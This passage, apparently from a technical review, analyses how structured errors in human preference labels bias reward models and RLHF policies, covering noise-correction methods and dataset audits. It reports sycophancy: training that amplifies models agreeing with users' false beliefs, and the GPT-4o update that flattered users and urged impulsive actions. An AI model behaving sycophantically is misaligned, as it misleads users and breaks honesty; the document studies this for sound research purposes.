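Comparisons alone can't distinguish the reward from a taste that all annotators share, as the model of stable habits showed. If every annotator gives some feature f, such as length, an extra weight c beyond what the written instruction allows, the reward model learns r + cf instead of the intended reward r. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, as in a simple version that Liu and colleagues describe, the fitted weight on length is the intended weight plus c.

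If one of two equally good responses is 200 words longer, a reward model with c = 0.3 per hundred words would score it 0.6 higher. More labels would not reduce this difference. Testing the reward model on new labels from the same annotators would not reveal the error, because a model that has learned the annotators' shared preference for length predicts those labels better than one that has not.

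A side preference doesn't enter the reward in this way, because a team can shuffle which side a response appears on, whereas the response's length is fixed once it is written. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) estimates a language-model judge's side preference together with the scores for many features. The side preference differed significantly between features, but allowing for those differences changed the scores by a median of only 1% of their spread, because the design balanced the two sides. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* proves that a side preference adds only variance to policy training if the order of the responses doesn't depend on their content.

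### From a three-point shift to a different policy

A shared preference need not be strong, or affect every label, to change the policy. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk follow their example of annotators under strain, in which the share choosing A on an evenly matched pair rises from 50% to 53%, through the rest of training. If the reward model fits that share exactly, the score difference rises from zero to

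log(0.53/0.47) ≈ 0.12.

The best policy under a penalty of strength τ (λ in Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk) then multiplies the odds of A against B by exp(0.12/τ). At τ = 0.1, the factor is e^1.2, or about 3.3. If the reference policy produces A and B equally often, 77% of the trained policy's responses that are either A or B will be A.

| Penalty τ | Factor on the odds of A | Share of A, starting from 50% |
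|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.13 | 53% |
| 0.5 | 1.27 | 56% |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 77% |
| 0.05 | 11 | 92% |

At τ = 1 the policy reproduces the annotators' 53%, and any weaker penalty makes the shift larger. The two formulas follow from the Bradley–Terry model and the training objective, but the three-point shift and the values of τ are illustrative. Real training stops before reaching the best policy, and a shared reward model rarely fits any one pair exactly.

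The effect also depends on how often annotators should have chosen A. If that rate is 90% and the same error raises it to 93%, the score difference grows by 0.39, and at τ = 0.1 the odds are 49 times what they would have been without the error.

Training enlarges real differences in quality as well. A response that should win 60% of comparisons has a reward advantage of 0.41, enough to outweigh an error of 0.12 in favour of its rival. The error matters most when the policy can write many responses of nearly equal quality, because it will then favour those with the feature that annotators overrate. If each extra hundred words adds a little reward, the total can outweigh a loss of quality.

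### When training makes a behaviour more common

A language model can write a huge number of responses to a prompt, so comparing two of them doesn't show how common a behaviour will become. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study this for sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false belief. They show that for any behaviour g,

average g after training − average g before = Cov(g, e^(r/τ)) / average of e^(r/τ).

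The covariance and the average on the right are taken over responses from the reference policy. The result follows because the best policy weights each of those responses by e^(r/τ). If g is 1 for responses that agree with the user's mistake and 0 for those that correct it, training increases agreement whenever the average of e^(r/τ) is higher among the agreeing responses than among the correcting ones.

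Suppose every agreeing response scores 0.12 higher than every correction, and τ is 0.1. If the reference policy agrees 30% of the time, the trained policy agrees 59% of the time. If the reference policy agrees 1% of the time, the trained policy agrees 3% of the time. The same error in the reward therefore does less harm when the reference policy was already almost certain to correct the user.

When a strong penalty keeps the policy from changing much, the average scores of agreeing and correcting responses are enough to predict which kind will become more common. When the penalty is weak, a few very high scores can matter more than the averages. Suppose all corrections score 0, while 95% of agreeing responses score −0.2 and 5% score 1. The agreeing responses are worse on average, and training with τ = 1 makes them slightly less common. With τ = 0.1, the policy strongly favors the rare high-scoring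 ones, and agreement rises from 30% to over 99%. The effect of a small amount of training can therefore be a misleading guide to the effect of more training.

Shapira and colleagues then relate the gap in average scores to the annotators' labels. They take every pair of an agreeing and a correcting response and average the log-odds that annotators prefer the agreeing one. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the agreeing responses get a higher average score exactly when this average is positive. It can be zero or negative even when annotators favour agreement in most pairs, because a few strong preferences for correction can outweigh many weak preferences for agreement.

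For example, suppose an agreeing response wins 60% of comparisons against nine corrections but only 1% against a tenth, excellent one. The average log-odds are

0.9 × 0.41 + 0.1 × (−4.60) ≈ −0.09,

so the corrections have the higher average score. Now suppose 14% of the labels flip at random. The nine narrow wins shrink from 0.41 to 0.29 each, but the decisive loss shrinks from −4.60 to −1.76, and the average becomes about +0.09. If annotators compare only these pairs, random flips have given the agreeing response an above-average score, and a small amount of training would make agreement more common. Symmetric flips can therefore have a directional effect when one kind of response wins narrowly and loses heavily.

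Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement. They added a user's mistaken belief, such as a tentative wrong answer, to factual questions. For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the endorsing responses a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts.

They then had a language model write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more responses made agreement more common on prompts where the reward model favoured it, and less common on the others. The researchers had measured the reward model's preference on responses from a different language model, so the result shows that the preference carries over between models.

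The experiment doesn't show whether the reward models learned the preference from biased labels or simply failed to recognise the right answer. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but didn't test, that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt labels the responses, because that person shares the mistake in it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, became noticeably more sycophantic after OpenAI began training it on a new kind of user feedback. OpenAI finished releasing the updated model on 25 April 2025. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

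The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". It also believes user ratings probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because they can favour agreeable answers. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI also blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

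A new reward can have this effect even with a modest weight. In a hypothetical example, the main reward is 0.1 lower for agreeing with a user's mistake than for correcting it, while the reward from user ratings is 0.5 higher. If user ratings make up a quarter of the total, the combined reward for agreeing is higher by 0.75 × (−0.1) + 0.25 × 0.5, or 0.05. By the condition Shapira and colleagues derive, a small amount of training would now increase agreement instead of reducing it.

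OpenAI also named other possible causes. The update changed how the model used memories of earlier conversations and added fresher training data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have contributed to sycophancy. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that removed only the user ratings, so it is unknown how much they contributed.

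The ratings also differ from preference labels because users were judging single answers. Many may sincerely have liked the flattery, but a thumbs-up for it is still an error by the standard of OpenAI's guidelines for its models, which discourage sycophancy.

The checks before release didn't prevent the problem. OpenAI's release checks included no test for sycophancy, and the results of its other automated tests generally looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly" off, but the company released it partly because users in a small trial seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a larger trial could have measured users' approval more precisely without revealing that some of it was for flattery.

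## Ways to fit a reward model when errors are structured

Developers can fit a reward model in ways that reduce the harm from wrong labels. Each of these methods assumes something about which labels are wrong, and some do more harm than ordinary fitting when that assumption is false.

### Correcting for a known flip rate

Suppose every label flips with the same known probability e, below one half. Let d be the score of the recorded choice minus the score of the other response. The ordinary loss is ℓ(d) = −log σ(d) for the recorded label and ℓ(−d) for the reversed label. The aim is to find a loss whose average over possible flips equals the ordinary loss on the true label.

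A weighted mix uℓ(d) + vℓ(−d) can do this. Counting d in favour of the true choice for a moment, the average of the mix over flips is

[(1 − e)u + ev] ℓ(d) + [(1 − e)v + eu] ℓ(−d).

The first bracket has to be 1 and the second 0, which gives u = (1 − e)/(1 − 2e) and v = −e/(1 − 2e). The corrected loss is therefore

[ (1 − e)ℓ(d) − eℓ(−d) ] / (1 − 2e).

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derived this loss for direct preference optimization (DPO) and showed that it also works for reward models. Since ℓ(−d) = ℓ(d) + d, it simplifies to

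ℓ(d) − d · e/(1 − 2e).

Random label flips shrink the differences between the reward model's scores. The corrected loss offsets this by adding a constant push towards every recorded choice, right or wrong. With 14% of labels flipped, a response preferred 80% of the time is chosen in only 71.6% of the labels, and the corrected loss recovers the original rate as (0.716 − 0.14)/0.72, or 80%.

The price is variance. A flip changes the corrected loss by d/(1 − 2e), so for a given true label its variance is

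e(1 − e)d² / (1 − 2e)².

This variance is 0.23d² at a flip rate of 14%, 6d² at 40% and about 25d² at 45%, and it grows without limit as the rate nears one half. Chowdhury and colleagues note that skipping the division by 1 − 2e keeps the variance bounded and gives the same best policy. But skipping it also shrinks the useful signal by the same factor, so the team needs just as many labels.

The corrected loss also has no lower limit. If nine out of ten labels on a comparison favour A, the correction at e = 0.14 raises the target preference for A to (0.9 − 0.14)/0.72, or 106%. No score difference can produce a preference above 100%, so the difference keeps growing during training. When each comparison has one label, a flexible network can increase the score difference without limit on every comparison, including those with flipped labels. The proofs in *Provably Robust DPO* avoid the problem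 by assuming bounded parameters. In practice, a team would have to stop training early or limit the size of the scores.

Two older losses behave better in this respect. One puts the flips into the likelihood:

−log[ (1 − e)σ(d) + eσ(−d) ].

Christiano and colleagues use this loss with e = 0.05 to allow for random answers. Chowdhury and colleagues call it biased because its average differs from the clean loss, but with the right e and enough data it recovers the same scores. The other is label smoothing, (1 − e)ℓ(d) + eℓ(−d), which has a plus sign where the corrected loss has a minus. It limits overfitting by discouraging extreme scores, but it doesn't undo the shrinkage. In the example, the true score difference is 1.39, ordinary fitting gives 0.92, and smoothing gives 0.64.

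Chowdhury and colleagues tested the corrected loss by training a small language model to write positive film reviews, using an automatic sentiment grader as the ground truth. They flipped 40% of the labels at random. After 1,000 steps, the average reward was 0.99 with the correction, 0.88 with ordinary DPO and 0.83 with smoothing. With a separate reward model, the figures were 0.94, 0.78 and 0.87, respectively. On Anthropic's dialogue data, with an assumed flip rate of 10%, the correction raised a Llama 2 model's win rate by 51% over its starting point, compared with 46% for ordinary DPO.

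### When the rate is wrong

In the film-review test, the flips matched the assumption exactly. No single rate fits the earlier example, where the flip rate is 5% for recipes and 30% for medical questions. For an 80% preference, the fitted score difference should be 1.39 on both topics. Correcting everything for an average rate of 14% changes it from 1.21 to 1.95 on recipes and from 0.49 to 0.69 on medical questions. The medical figure improves a little, but the recipe figure overshoots and the gap between the topics widens.

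Correcting for random flips also makes directional error larger. Suppose a habit shared by raters moves the preference rate for one response in an evenly matched pair from 50% to 53%. Correcting for 14% random flips raises that rate to 54.2% and the unwanted score difference from 0.12 to 0.17.

Bursts of errors that are unrelated to content do not bias the corrected loss. The derivation used only each label's average chance of flipping, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages even when the flips are correlated. However, the correction does not use information about which labels are bad. The likelihood version could do so by giving each label its own e, calculated from the probability that the annotator was in a bad state at the time. This seems a natural next step, but none of the studies in this section tried it.

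The error rate can be estimated from anchor items, whose correct answers are already settled. If 40 annotators each judged 30 of these items, the 1,200 checked labels would be enough to estimate a 14% error rate to within about one percentage point, provided errors were independent. But all the annotators would be judging the same 30 items, so their errors may be correlated and the estimate less precise. The items are also probably easier than ordinary comparisons, so the estimate would probably be too low.

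### Flip rates that depend on the comparison

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, keep the likelihood version and let the flip probability vary:

εᵢ = σ( w · h(xᵢ) + w₀ ).

Here h(xᵢ) contains features of comparison i, such as the average length of the two responses, the absolute difference in their lengths, and how predictable the text is to the language model. The flip model starts training first, during a warm-up, and training then alternates between the weights w and the policy.

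If p is the model's current probability for the recorded choice, the method multiplies the ordinary training push by

(1 − 2ε)p / [ (1 − 2ε)p + ε ].

When ε is 14%, a label to which the model assigns 90% probability keeps 82% of its influence on training, and one to which it assigns 10% keeps 34%. At ε = 50%, the label has no influence. Above 50%, the model learns from the label as if the annotator had chosen the other response.

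Xu and colleagues compared the method with others on UltraFeedback, a dataset whose preferences come from a language model. They flipped labels using a rule based on features of each pair of responses. The figures below show how often a small model, Pythia-1B, picked the better response on clean test data.

| Flipped labels | Ordinary DPO | Correction for one rate | Pair-dependent rate |
|---|---|---|---|
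| None added | 68% | 70% | 73% |
| 20% | 59% | 62% | 70% |
| 40% | 52% | 48% | 71% |

At 40%, correcting for a single rate was worse than no correction. The pair-dependent method lost almost no accuracy, and it had a similar lead with larger models. But the simulated flips came from the same family of features that the method uses, although for these runs the researchers restricted its flip model to length. The simulation also reversed the label of every pair above a threshold, and human errors are unlikely to be that regular. With no added flips, the gain in accuracy did not carry over to the text the model wrote, which won 66.9% of comparisons against the starting model's text, compared with 67.0% for ordinary DPO.

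The method also has an ambiguity. Replacing ε with 1 − ε and p with 1 − p leaves the probability of every label unchanged, so we can't tell from the labels on a group of long answers whether annotators consistently mislabel them or the other responses are better. The model can resolve the ambiguity only by generalizing from other comparisons. The guarantees are circular for the same reason. The theorem that the policy is correct assumes a correct flip model, and the theorem that the flip model converges assumes a correct policy.

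These features also cannot describe an annotator's preference for longer responses. An annotator with this preference errs only when the shorter response should win. The features give the size of the length difference but not which response is longer, so the flip probability is the same whichever response should win.

### Treating surprising labels as errors

Another approach does not fix the flip rate in advance and treats a label as suspect if the reward model gives it a low probability. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, trained ten reward models on Anthropic's human preference labels, each in a different random order. For about a quarter of the training labels, the models' average score was higher for the rejected response. In one case, the annotator had preferred "That's a tough one" to a paragraph of sensible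 advice on how to study for a test.

The researchers then replaced each label with a soft one. The new target is σ(μ) instead of 1, where μ is the models' average score difference in favour of the recorded choice. The target falls below one half when the models score the other response higher on average. To check this approach, they had GPT-4 judge the validation set. Its judgments matched 96% of the labels in the group of 500 with the highest μ, 54% in the group with μ closest to zero, and 16% in the group with the lowest μ.

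Wang and colleagues' method finds labels that conflict with the predictions of ten language models, and many of those labels are probably wrong. But all ten models learned from the same annotators, so their errors aren't independent. If most annotators overrate length, the models will too, and the method will reverse the labels of the few who rightly chose a shorter answer.

Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested a related method called RIME on simulated robots. RIME keeps labels that fit the reward model's predictions and reverses some that contradict them. They flipped labels either uniformly or in patterns, for example on pairs of movements that looked alike or pairs where the reward model's predictions were uncertain. At a 10% flip rate, patterned flips did more harm than uniform ones in 83% of cases.

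The results varied a lot between robots. With 30% of labels flipped where the reward model was unsure, a running robot earned 182 points, compared with 473 under uniform flips. A walking robot earned more with the first kind of flips (498 points) than with uniform flips (363). Each score is an average of five runs, and the scores varied widely between runs.

Li and colleagues also compared RIME with three methods that don't try to remove noise. RIME came first in 6% of settings for the running robot, 37% for the walking robot and 44% for a four-legged one. Four equally good methods would each come first 25% of the time, so RIME did worse than that on the running robot and better on the other two. Li and colleagues take these results as a sign of how badly denoising can fail, but only the result for the running robot supports that.

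Another experiment used vision-language models as annotators. In a pole-balancing task, the smallest model got 46% of comparisons wrong, yet the robot learned far better than when the same share of labels was flipped uniformly at random, because most of the model's mistakes were on images that looked alike. A larger model got only 7% wrong, but the robot did worse than with 7% of labels flipped uniformly at random, though that comparison used a single run.

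### Correcting the policy update

Some developers correct the reward during policy training. El Mansouri, Seddik and Lahlou (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, consider rewards that are either 1 for a good response or 0 for a bad one. A bad response gets a 1 with probability ρ⁺, and a good one gets a 0 with probability ρ⁻. The corrected reward is

(observed reward − ρ⁺) / (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻).

The corrected reward averages 1 for a good response and 0 for a bad one. The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the policy write several responses to a prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each reward. Standard GRPO also divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which cancels the correction. The researchers therefore either leave out that division or divide by an estimate of the true standard deviation.

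They tested the method on real errors, though these came from automatic reward models rather than people. One reward model for school mathematics wrongly rejected 39% of correct answers and wrongly accepted 2% of incorrect ones. A small Llama model trained on its rewards solved 52.5% of problems without the correction and 59.2% with it. The gains were 2 to 5 percentage points for three other pairings of a policy and a reward model, and at most 1.5 points on programming tasks.

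It is unclear how much of this comes from handling errors. Without the division by the standard deviation, subtracting the group average removes ρ⁺ from the numerator. The correction then multiplies every reward difference by 1/(1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻), which is constant because the experiments used one pair of rates for all prompts. For the mathematics reward model, it is 1.7. Lowering the penalty τ would have a similar effect. This might also explain why the Llama model reached 71.0% when trained with simulated flips and the correction, but only 65.7% when trained on perfect rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction acts as regularisation.

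A constant factor can't change which response in a group scores higher. If the reward model scores a certain kind of wrong answer above correct ones, the correction widens the gap.

### Fitting annotators and rewards together

None of the methods so far uses the annotators' names. In the pairwise model of stable habits, each annotator j has a discrimination bⱼ, and a team can estimate these along with the reward by maximising

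Σ log σ( bⱼdᵢ ) − Σ (bⱼ − 1)² / 2s².

The first sum is over labels, where j is the annotator who gave label i, and the second is over annotators. Fitting alternates between improving the scores with b fixed and improving b with the scores fixed. Unlike Dawid and Skene's method, this one can use comparisons that have only one label, because the reward model's prediction takes the place of a second label.

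The second sum pulls every annotator's b towards the pool's average of 1, and s sets how much annotators usually differ. Annotators with few labels need this pull most. If scores typically differ by about 1, the standard error of b is about 0.12 with 500 labels and about 0.83 with ten. Suppose s is 0.3 and two annotators both have a raw estimate of 0.2, which would make their labels nearly useless. The estimate moves to about 0.31 for the annotator with 500 labels and to about 0.91 for the one with ten, because ten labels provide little evidence.

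Liu and colleagues object that using a single number for an annotator's reliability assumes it is the same in every context, although someone may be excellent on medicine and careless with poems. They describe extensions that let preferences depend on information about the annotator through a low-rank matrix, which limits the number of parameters to estimate.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, fitted a two-stage version to real human labels. They ran Dawid and Skene's method with three possible answers (A, B or a tie), then trained a policy on the inferred winners, weighting comparisons where reliable annotators agreed up to 1.8 times as heavily as those where they split evenly. On MultiPref, which has 10,461 comparisons and 227 named annotators, the method raised a Llama 3 model's win rate on a standard benchmark from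 35.6% to 38.3%. About 70% of the gain remained without the weights.

Much of the benefit may have come from leaving out contested comparisons. The method classed 29% of comparisons as ties and dropped them, while a simple vote dropped 12%. Just removing the labels that annotators said they were least confident about gave half of the method's gain on a second benchmark, though less on the first. A fairer test would drop the same number of comparisons, chosen only by how close the vote was.

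The reliability score is also hard to interpret. It averages an annotator's accuracy on true wins for A, true wins for B and true ties. Someone who always picks the better response but never reports a tie scores 0.67, and the average in MultiPref was 0.65. The lowest scores, below 0.4, mostly belonged to people with very few labels. Huang and colleagues recognise that these low scores reflect a lack of data, which is a problem shrinkage would help with.

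Their second dataset, HelpSteer2, doesn't identify annotators. The researchers treated each position in the list of annotations as one person, so everyone who gave the third annotation became "annotator 3". They found stable differences between positions and still saw gains in most comparisons. But positions can differ for reasons other than reliability, for example if a project collects later annotations only when the first annotators disagree.

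Joint fitting fails in the same way agreement does. If thirty annotators overrate length and ten don't, the reward model learns the majority's bias and predicts the other ten poorly. Their b falls, so the method gives even less weight to the annotators who were right.

### Discounting old labels

When preferences change over time, old labels may mislead. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, a paper first released in 2024, multiply each label's loss by a weight that falls with age:

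− Σ γ^(T − tᵢ − 1) · log σ(dᵢ).

Here tᵢ is the time step of label i, T is the current time step, and γ lies between 0 and 1. A γ near 1 weights all labels almost equally, while a small γ puts most of the weight on the newest labels.

The choice of γ balances the bias from using old labels against the noise from using few labels. Suppose the share of annotators who prefer the longer of two sound answers falls steadily from 60% in week one to 40% in week ten, and each week brings 50 labels on such pairs. The next table shows the error, in percentage points, when a weighted average of the labels is used to estimate the right share. The total error combines the standard error with the bias if week ten's share is the right one.

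| γ | Standard error | Bias if week ten is right | Total error | Bias if week one is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discount) | 2.2 | 10.0 | 10.2 | 10.0 |
| 0.8 | 2.6 | 6.2 | 6.7 | 13.8 |
| 0.5 | 4.1 | 2.2 | 4.6 | 17.8 |
| Week ten only | 7.1 | 0 | 7.1 | 20.0 |

If users' tastes have changed along with the annotators', halving a label's weight with each week of age works best of the four. If the annotators have picked up a habit but the target hasn't changed since week one, the more a method favors newer labels, the worse its result. Labels alone can't distinguish the two cases, since a drift shared by the annotators can look just like a change in what is good.

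If the target has not changed, a team could keep the old labels at full weight, fit a separate response-length term for each week, and leave those terms out when scoring responses. It would have to estimate the size of those terms from the repeated anchor items.

Son and colleagues also split the error into a part from limited data and a part from drift. In their theory, γ is 1 − √(B/(dT)), where B is an upper bound on the total drift and d is here the number of parameters, so choosing γ requires knowing roughly how much preferences have moved. In a synthetic test with 2,000 comparisons over 100 steps, ordinary DPO did worst, and accuracy was about the same for values of γ between 0.5 and 0.9.

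They then fine-tuned Llama 2 on preferences that changed partway through. In one test, one automatic grader supplied the early labels and another supplied the later ones. When the switch came late and the graders disagreed on most pairs, discounting raised accuracy by up to 20 points. When they disagreed on 70% of pairs or fewer, discounting made little difference. In another test, survey opinions shifted gradually from those of Americans to those of Germans, Japanese or Brazilians, and discounting reached just over 60% accuracy, compared with about 55% for ordinary training. Adding the date to the prompt barely helped.

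With no drift, discounting did as well as ordinary DPO. This is reassuring, but the task may simply have had more labels than it needed. With γ = 0.95 over 100 steps, the weighted labels give about as much precision as 39 steps of equally weighted labels.

In one group of tests, the researchers calculated γ from the date of the change, which a real team would rarely know. In all the tests, the latest preferences were right by design, so the results couldn't show the harm described in the table's last column. *Noise-corrected GRPO* leaves noise that changes over time to future work.

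### Holding out whole annotators, vendors or weeks

Teams usually choose settings such as e, s and γ by testing the fitted model on held-out labels. If they choose those labels at random, the held-out labels contain the same patterns of error as the training labels.

Suppose two vendors label pairs of equally good responses. One vendor's annotators choose the longer response 70% of the time, and the other's choose it half the time. A reward model trained on equal numbers of labels from both learns to favour length. It is right on 60% of a random sample of held-out labels, which looks like skill, but the extra ten points come from the first vendor's preference for longer responses. If the team trains on one vendor's labels and tests on the other's, accuracy is 50% whichever vendor it trains on.

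Structured errors also bias flip-rate estimates. Chowdhury and colleagues recommend tuning the flip rate e by cross-validation. With a random split, this would mostly measure how many labels the model can't predict. The model can predict a mistake that annotators share, so the mistake counts as signal and the estimated rate is too low.

A team should choose what data to hold out based on how it will use the result. To test whether a model works for people outside the annotator pool, the team should hold out whole annotators. To choose γ, it should train on earlier weeks and test on later ones, provided the later labels are the right target. All labels on the same anchor item should stay on the same side of the split. In the opinion test, Son and colleagues held out the last time step and shared no prompts between training and test data.

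Grouped validation also estimates precision more accurately. If agreement with the reward model varies between annotators with a standard deviation of five points, a test on eight held-out annotators with 500 labels each has a standard error of about 1.9 points. Treating the same 4,000 labels as independent would give a standard error of 0.7 points. When the data come from two vendors, only two tests that hold out a vendor are possible, and neither would detect a taste that both vendors share.

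### Where the errors in the tests came from

| Method | Error it assumes | Errors in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Chowdhury and colleagues | One flip rate for all labels | Simulated, plus human labels with an assumed rate |
| Xu and colleagues | Flip rate depends on the pair | Simulated from features of the pair |
| Wang and colleagues | Wrong labels surprise the reward model | Human labels |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | One rate for each kind of mistake | Simulated, plus real reward-model errors |
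| Huang and colleagues | Fixed error rates for each annotator | Human labels |
| Son and colleagues | Old labels reflect outdated preferences | Simulated drift |

None of these studies tested a method on human labels with identified bursts or shared errors. The human datasets may well contain both, but no one had marked where they were, so a better benchmark score can't show that a method dealt with them. Benchmarks judged by a language model also can't show whether a method removed an error that people and language models share.

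### The case for doing nothing

Im and Li argue that ordinary training often copes with noise by itself. They prove that if the model represents the two kinds of example as tight, well-separated clusters, its error stays close to zero for any flip rate up to

½ − (a constant) × √(log N / N),

where N is the number of labels and the constant grows as the clusters spread out. The result covers training that stops after a limited number of steps, before the model has memorised the flips. It also gives larger models an advantage if they separate the examples better. In experiments, an instruction-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters had the widest separation and tolerated the most flips, while one with 3 billion had the narrowest and tolerated the fewest. Im and Li suggest measuring the separation first and using a noise-robust method only where it is poor.

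Group-based policy training also offers some protection. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that GRPO still improves on the reference policy as long as the error rates ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ add up to less than 1, although it levels off at a lower accuracy than with perfect rewards. In their simulations, a small Qwen model reached 74% accuracy with perfect rewards, 71% when 5% of wrong answers and 15% of right ones got the wrong reward, and 62% when those rates were 30% and 40%.

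When errors are scattered, it is often reasonable to leave them uncorrected, and collecting more labels may be safer than applying a correction that assumes the wrong error rate. However, Xu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a 10% increase in flipped labels can cut a model's win rate by 30%.

Both proofs, however, hold only if errors don't depend on the response once its true quality is known. In group-based training, subtracting the group's average reward removes an error that raises every reward in the group equally. A preference for length raises the rewards of only the longer responses, so subtracting the average doesn't remove it, and sampling more responses makes the policy learn it more precisely.

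## How to audit a preference dataset for structured error

A team audits a preference dataset by checking its labels for bursts, drift and shared error before fitting the final reward model. The errors it finds determine whether it should correct the labels, discount some of them or leave them alone. In the invented dataset, the team would check 20,000 labels that forty annotators at two vendors gave over ten weeks.

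### What to record

The audit has to begin before labeling starts, because nobody can later reconstruct who gave each label, when they gave it, or on which side of the screen each response appeared.

| Record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Annotator | Measuring one person's habits |
| Time of each label | Putting labels in order and finding sessions and breaks |
| Batch and vendor | Comparing people who share managers, training and schedules |
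| Side shown | Separating a side preference from a preference for a response |
| Guideline version, with reviewers' comments | Dating changes in the standard |
| Models compared | Separating new material from new habits |

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that the RLHF datasets open to analysis often include timestamps, identify annotators less reliably, and usually lack any record of breaks, workload or what annotators had read earlier. A dataset can identify each annotator by a random code instead of a name.

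The team should also keep the labels it rejects. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) considered 22 datasets for their study of careless annotators, *Balancing Quality and Variation*, but could use only two, because most public datasets don't identify such annotators or include their answers.

It also helps to choose the tests and thresholds before looking at the labels. With forty annotators and a 5% false-alarm rate, each test will flag about two people even if everyone worked carefully.

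### Testing for bursts

The simplest test uses only the side of the screen that an annotator chose. If the software places responses at random, a careful annotator's lefts and rights look like coin tosses. For L lefts and R rights, the expected number of runs, or unbroken stretches of the same choice, is

1 + 2LR / (L + R).

If 250 lefts and 250 rights are in random order, they form 251 runs (unbroken stretches of the same side) on average, with a standard deviation of about 11. Someone who stops reading and keeps clicking the same side produces longer runs, and therefore fewer of them.

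A short burst of same-side clicks may barely change the total number of runs. Twenty left clicks in a row reduce it by about ten, less than one standard deviation. The length of the longest run is a more sensitive measure. If all forty annotators choose carefully, the chance that any of them produces a run of 19 or more is about 4%, so a run of 20 is worth checking.

Trends and regular cycles also change the number of runs, as the University of Oslo explains in its description of the test. A software fault can change it too. If a fault puts the newest model's response on the left for a whole afternoon, a careful annotator who prefers that model will produce a long run of left choices. The record of which side each response appeared on would reveal the fault.

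Random clicking leaves no pattern in an annotator's sequence of left and right choices. To look for it, the team can fit a reward model to everyone else's labels and mark each of that annotator's labels as a surprise if the model predicted the other choice. Surprises should cluster during a burst of random clicking.

The clustering can be too faint to detect in one annotator's labels. The invented annotator from the channel models flips 10% of labels in the good state and 50% in bad spells of about 11 labels. If the reward model is wrong on a random quarter of comparisons, surprises make up 30% of labels in the good state and 50% in the bad one. The correlation between neighbouring surprises is then 0.015, but its standard error from one person's 500 labels is 0.045. Pooling all forty annotators and adding the correlations at the first ten distances gives a total of about 0.10, with a standard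 error of 0.02. The team could therefore establish that some of its annotators have bursts, but not identify which ones.

To see what chance would produce, the team can shuffle each annotator's surprises within each week, recalculate the total, and repeat this 1,000 times. Shuffling within weeks leaves slow drift and differences between people unchanged, so neither can cause a false alarm. A block of difficult comparisons can still cause one, unless each annotator sees the material in a random order.

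Attention checks, easy questions that test whether someone is reading, catch only some lapses. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examines crowd workers who each labelled 200 images, with ten attention checks mixed in. It highlights three whose accuracy changed during the session. One was nearly perfect for about 120 images, then deteriorated sharply and passed only six checks. The other two passed the checks even though their accuracy also drifted. Because the study selected these three for their drift, they show that attention checks can miss drift but not how often they do.

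Welz and Alfons (2023), in *When Respondents Don't Care Anymore*, look for the point in a long questionnaire after which a person stops paying attention and their answers become inconsistent with the usual patterns, or repetitive, as in 1-2-3-4-5. Their method sets its threshold to limit how many attentive people it flags. A preference audit could use surprises as the measure of inconsistency, but the method assumes that people stay careless once they start, while an annotator can recover from a burst. Even with a 1% false-alarm rate per person, there is a 33% chance of flagging at least one of forty careful annotators.

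### Testing for drift

Anchor items with settled answers let the team track accuracy over time. *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that preferences often have no correct answer. The anchor items therefore have to be cases that the written instruction decides.

Suppose the team wants to detect a fall in anchor agreement from 85% to 80%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real fall of this size. The number of anchor labels it needs in each period is

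n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.85 × 0.15 + 0.80 × 0.20) / 0.05² ≈ 900.

The values 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard normal quantiles for the 5% level and the 80% power. The second bracket adds the variances of a single label in the two periods, and the denominator is the square of the fall.

The invented dataset has only 120 such labels a week, three from each annotator, so each period would have to last seven and a half weeks. Comparing the first five weeks with the last five would detect the fall 63% of the time. Comparing two single weeks would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall only if agreement dropped from 85% to about 70%.

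Even these figures are optimistic, because they treat the labels as independent. All forty annotators judge the same three items, so a harder set of items would look like a decline. If labels on the same item have a correlation of 0.1, the team needs about 4,400 labels per period instead of 900. The team would do better to settle the answers to a few hundred items in advance and give each annotator a different random selection every week.

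Repeated items avoid the problem of changing difficulty, and McNemar's test suits them well. It ignores items that received the same answer both times and tests whether the changed answers moved mostly in one direction. When Zamaraeva and colleagues applied it to their hidden repeats, the second annotator had changed two answers, both to "annoying". The p value was 0.5, because two changes would go in the same direction half the time by chance. Even when all the changes go in the same direction, at least six are needed for a p value below 0.05.

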